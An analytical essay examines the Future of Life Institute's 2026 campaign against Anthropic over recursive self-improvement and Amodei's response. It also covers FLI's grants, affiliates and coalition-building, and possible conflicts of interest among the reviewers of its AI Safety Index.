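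FLI's main complaint is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. FLI notes in its press release that Anthropic warned in 2023 about using advanced AI for AI research. Yet by 2026 the company was telling investors that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its own code. FLI also cites a report by the evaluation group METR as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI had nearly doubled the speed of AI development. FLI adds that the company dropped promises to pause unsafe development and supported a California safety bill only after legislators removed key provisions.

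In the same release Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement. FLI's evidence does not establish that, since the release gives no comparable figures for OpenAI or Google, and FLI reported in its own index that OpenAI, Google and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The case for singling out Anthropic rests more on the gap between its warnings and its conduct than on proof that it is more dangerous than its rivals.

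### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that how dangerous AI becomes depends on how people build it, and that a careful company can improve the whole industry. Other companies copy its safety methods, and adopt its practices because they compete for the same staff. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, but Amodei conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field.

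Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted to slow it down. The essay proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve future models.

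Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this far too little. Even if the dangerous stage was still six generations of models away, which Häggström thought optimistic, six waiting periods of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Anthropic could also keep using its older models for the same research during those weeks.

Aguirre and Amodei both want binding laws on recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they disagree about what Anthropic should do until those laws exist. Aguirre wants it to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to lobby for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more good by staying near the front of AI development. The pause letter asked all the main labs to stop together, so Aguirre, FLI's president, is now asking more of Anthropic than FLI asked of any single company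 in 2023.

Many safety researchers inside the labs share FLI's fears but have stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he said this in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a public warning. FLI uses Hubinger's estimate as evidence against Anthropic. Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and someone in his position could reasonably stay to work on one.

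In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). FLI had assumed something similar in 2023, when it wrote that the labs wanted a pause but could not risk stopping alone.

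Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the MisAnthropic Statement, was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than others. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that any company doing so must do "everything in [its] power" to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By that standard, a 14-day wait is hard to defend as Anthropic's best effort.

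### Whether FLI contradicted itself

FLI's three judgments of Anthropic are compatible. In February, Tegmark praised a single decision by the company and warned against relying on company policies. Anthropic's first place among nine companies in the July ranking meant only that it did better than its rivals, and the reviewers still gave it a D+ for existential safety.

The index and the MisAnthropic Statement are harder to reconcile on published safety commitments. Anthropic got its best grade, a B+, for information sharing, and the index credits it with a relatively detailed safety framework. The MisAnthropic Statement regards much of this as "safety branding". If that is right, the index gives companies too much credit for what they publish, but Anthropic would still rank first. Without information sharing, the published domain grades put Anthropic at about 2.4 and OpenAI at about 2.0.

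FLI's actions are harder to reconcile when viewed as incentives for companies. The index gives companies a reason to improve, because a better grade helps their reputation. Four months after Anthropic ranked first, FLI's leaders told investors and the public to reject the company, and their press release did not mention the ranking. Executives at other companies might conclude that a good grade from FLI is worth little. FLI could answer that Anthropic's C+ was never an endorsement, and that it prefers laws that apply to every company to relying on competition between them.

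## Research institutes and campaign groups allied with FLI

Three FLI leaders signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which another organization, CAIS, wrote and released. People who disagree about nearly everything else can sign the same statement, but observers sometimes treat a shared signature as proof of a "network" around FLI. That word can also refer to joint events, or to stronger ties such as grants and shared founders or advisers. A grant gives the recipient a reason to stay on good terms with FLI, and a founder who sits on two boards can influence both organizations.

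### CSER, FHI and CSET

FLI's closest early ties were with CSER, the Cambridge center that helped organize the San Juan conference. Tallinn co-founded both organizations, and Musk advised them. CSER (2015) attributed Musk's $10 million gift to "CSER advisor Elon Musk" and called FLI's staff "our colleagues". But FLI administered the money, and CSER's announcement described no role for the center in choosing recipients.

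A later, much smaller link is FLI's grant to Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, whom the database Granted AI identifies as a CSER researcher. *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI* lists Belfield among the winners. Belfield proposed an international agency to monitor large-scale computing, along with a shared research laboratory modeled on CERN. Only countries that accepted the agency's checks would be allowed to import large numbers of AI chips. The grant was probably about $15,000, since Siviq's copy of FLI's 2024 tax filing shows that FLI gave that amount to Metagov, whose researcher Joshua Tan won in the same category.

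The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford. He sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and joined Musk and Hassabis on their panel at Asilomar. FHI also benefited from Musk's gift. FLI's 2015 call for proposals invited plans for new centers on policy and forecasting as well as research projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Bostrom won $1.5 million to set up a center with Cambridge for research on AI strategy and policy. That was about a fifth of the first round's funding and roughly eight times the average grant. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

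Grant records give no reason to list the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, among FLI's allies. Neither CSET nor Georgetown appears among the recipients in FLI's 2024 tax filing or in the institutional grants that FLI highlights for 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy has funded both CSET and FLI, but it has funded much of the field, and a shared donor does not make two organizations partners. The grant records cannot rule out joint events or staff who have worked at both.

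### The groups FLI pays

FLI made $26.7 million in grants in 2025, about 58% of its spending. Its earlier accounts show grants of $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, so the total more than tripled in a year.

FLI awarded Encode $250,000 to spend on any of its work. It published the award in February 2025 (*Encode*, 2025), months before OpenAI asked Encode, in a subpoena, to identify its funders. FLI's *2024 Grants* lists it as a 2024 award. The tax filing does not list Encode separately because FLI paid it through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as part of a $2.47 million payment for several projects.

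The table shows some of the main policy and advocacy recipients, with the year FLI assigns to each grant. The 2025 figures come from FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) and *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026).

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | 2024 | $250,000 | general support |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | 2024 | $1,500,000 | general support |
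| Federation of American Scientists | 2024 | $750,000 | study of how AI affects nuclear and other global risks |
| Institute for Family Studies | 2025 | $550,000 | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project |
| Faith Matters Foundation | 2025 | $174,000 | Latter-day Saint discussions of AI |
| Future Coalition | 2024 | $25,000 | advocacy for "human-centered" AI |

These are only a small part of what FLI gave away. FLI's *2025 Grants* describes some of that year's institutional awards, including renewed support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but does not break down the full $26.7 million. FLI also tells applicants that it may pay them from one of its donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts held by another organization. FLI's own financial reports may therefore understate how much money it directs.

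Some of the money supports journalism. One of the 2024 awards went to Tarbell, which pays established journalists to report on AI companies and their lobbying. In 2025 FLI also funded a reporting project called "Unmasking AI", and it says it has no editorial control over the results. Such reporting may be accurate and independent, but readers should know that an organization campaigning against the companies helped pay for it.

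FLI's grants have also moved from research toward organizing the public. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* program offered up to $5 million in 2025, in grants of about $100,000 to $500,000. FLI said the program was needed because legislators "do not feel sufficient pressure to take action", and it preferred applicants who would use professional organizers. The 14 projects include work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a campaign to build "parent power", and an effort to win acceptance for an international moratorium on scaling up AI. FLI is paying to build a constituency for its policies, as other advocacy organizations do. A union or parents' group that receives this money may hold its views sincerely, but its campaign isn't evidence of public pressure that arose without FLI.

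A second program, for religious groups, offered up to $1.5 million in 2026. It supported 16 projects, including an evangelical podcast and retreats, training for Reform rabbis, and a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa. Applicants had to propose "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. FLI let each group choose its own, but its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* gave as an example an evangelical letter opposing uncontrollable "smarter-than-human machines", which is close to FLI's own position. The grants cannot pay for lobbying or support for political candidates.

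The worst known episode in FLI's grantmaking was its $100,000 offer to the Nya Dagbladet foundation, which it withdrew before paying anything. According to Tegmark, FLI promised the money before finishing its checks and then took three months to find out what kind of publication it was dealing with. That was careless, but it does not show that FLI shared the site's politics, and withdrawing the offer is evidence that it did not.

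### The Future of Life Foundation and other affiliates

A few organizations are much closer to FLI than its ordinary grantees. The Future of Life Foundation shares FLI's mission but concentrates on starting new organizations and large projects, while FLI does research, advocacy and grantmaking. FLI's 2025 accounts list its executive director, Aguirre, as a board member of the foundation and of six other nonprofits. Those six include the Lightcone Foundation, which is FLI's main funder, and the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the economic gains from advanced AI.

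The affiliates also share costs. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other expenses, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consultants. Tegmark took no pay from FLI in 2024 but received $457,840 from a related organization, according to the tax filing.

Aguirre is also on the board of Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity nonprofit to which FLI gave $169,000 in 2024. In its tax filing for that year, FLI reported that it had identified no conflicts of interest. Aguirre may have joined the board later, or FLI's directors may have considered the matter and found no conflict. FLI's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) requires directors to disclose potential conflicts, which can include a competing duty to another organization. But under the policy, developing a project with an organization where a director also holds a position does not by itself create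 a conflict.

### The coalition of 2026

In January 2026 FLI brought together conservative academics, church leaders, union representatives and progressive organizers, who would not normally campaign together. About 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming, according to a Verge article excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Aguirre opened the meeting by claiming that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated, as the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* recounts.

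FLI published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on March 4. It has 33 principles under five headings, although Dawn reported 34. One principle repeats FLI's 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Others go well beyond the 2025 statement, calling for safety tests on chatbots before release, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The principles on family and faith appeal to religious conservatives, while those on monopolies and shared prosperity appeal to unions and the left.

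Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* names former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and businessman Richard Branson among the signatories. They agreed only "with the spirit of" the principles. Rice's signature is therefore good evidence that FLI can win support from senior Democrats, but weak evidence that she favors any particular principle, such as the ban on superintelligence. The coalition's breadth helps FLI politically because legislators of either party can find someone they trust on the list. But the signatories may split once a bill forces them to choose between, say, strict liability for developers and lighter regulation of business.

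FLI has paid some partners in this broader campaign, including the Institute for Family Studies, the Faith Matters Foundation, and several union and religious projects. Bannon, Rice and Branson are not among the recipients in FLI's 2024 tax filing or in the awards above, so their known tie to FLI is a signature. The distinction between grant recipients and signatories is less clear for religious organizations. Applications for FLI's religious grants closed on February 2, five days after the New Orleans meeting ended, and FLI planned to choose the winners in May. A church group could therefore have signed the declaration while waiting for a decision on its application. Its signature would then be less independent than Bannon's or Rice's, though this would not mean that FLI had bought it.

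FLI announced on March 9 that Florida Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. FLI accepts no government money, so Florida is presumably not paying for its help. The arrangement may still benefit FLI, because legislators would give more weight to reports collected by a state than to reports collected by FLI.

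In 2024, FLI funded a leadership project by The Elders, the group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. In September 2026, the two organizations co-sponsored a New York forum on autonomous weapons with six governments, the Red Cross and others. Governments at the forum called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. Their participation suggests that the call had support well beyond FLI's grantees.

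### Encode's president as a grader of the labs

Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder and president, was one of the seven reviewers who graded AI companies for the July 2026 AI Safety Index. FLI's web page for the index calls the panel "independent" and describes Revanur's role at Encode but does not mention FLI's $250,000 grant.

The grant gives Revanur a reason to keep FLI's goodwill, since Encode might want more money. It isn't evidence that FLI told Revanur what grades to give, or that Revanur graded unfairly. FLI has no obvious interest in ranking Google above Meta, for example. If the money had any effect, it would more likely make a reviewer harsher on the whole industry, which would lower the grades without changing the order much.

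OpenAI has a more specific reason to object. Less than a year before Revanur helped grade the company, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, and Encode's general counsel had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. Revanur would have had grounds to resent OpenAI even if FLI had never funded Encode.

The published scores give a rough limit on how much one reviewer could have changed the result. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one who marked OpenAI a full letter too low throughout would have lowered its overall score by about 0.14 points. OpenAI finished 0.38 points behind Anthropic, so a single reviewer would have had to mark it about 2.7 points too low in every domain, the difference between a B- and an F, to account for the gap. However, reviewers graded only the domains they knew, and each would count for more on a smaller panel. With three reviewers per domain, an error of a little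 over one letter in every domain would be enough.

The letter grades are easier to change than the rankings. OpenAI scored 2.28 and received a C, and the published grades fit a scale on which a C+ starts at 2.3. On a full panel, one reviewer raising OpenAI's grade by one letter in a single domain would add about 0.024 points, just about enough for a C+. A biased reviewer could therefore have kept OpenAI from getting a C+ without affecting its second place. There is no evidence that this happened, and outsiders cannot check because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

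FLI's conflict-of-interest policy does little to address the concern that a reviewer for the index might be too close to FLI. It covers directors, officers, committee members and staff, who must disclose potential conflicts and leave the room while the others discuss and vote. It does not mention outside reviewers or grant recipients, and "committee members" seems to refer to committees of FLI's board, not the index's review panel. Even if the policy covered the panel, it would fit this case badly, because its purpose is to stop insiders from benefiting at FLI's expense.

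Like Revanur, the reviewer Stuart Russell has a link to FLI's money. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2024 FLI gave $365,000 to another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to support its collaboration with the center. FLI also gave $1.5 million that year to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped found. These sums are larger than Encode's, but Russell is a prominent scientist with many other sources of support and probably depends less on FLI.

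Experts who care enough about AI safety to grade nine companies will often work for groups that FLI funds, and excluding them all would shrink the pool of reviewers. FLI could instead disclose its grants beside the reviewers' names. Without publishing individual grades, it could also report whether leaving out any one reviewer would change any company's letter grade.
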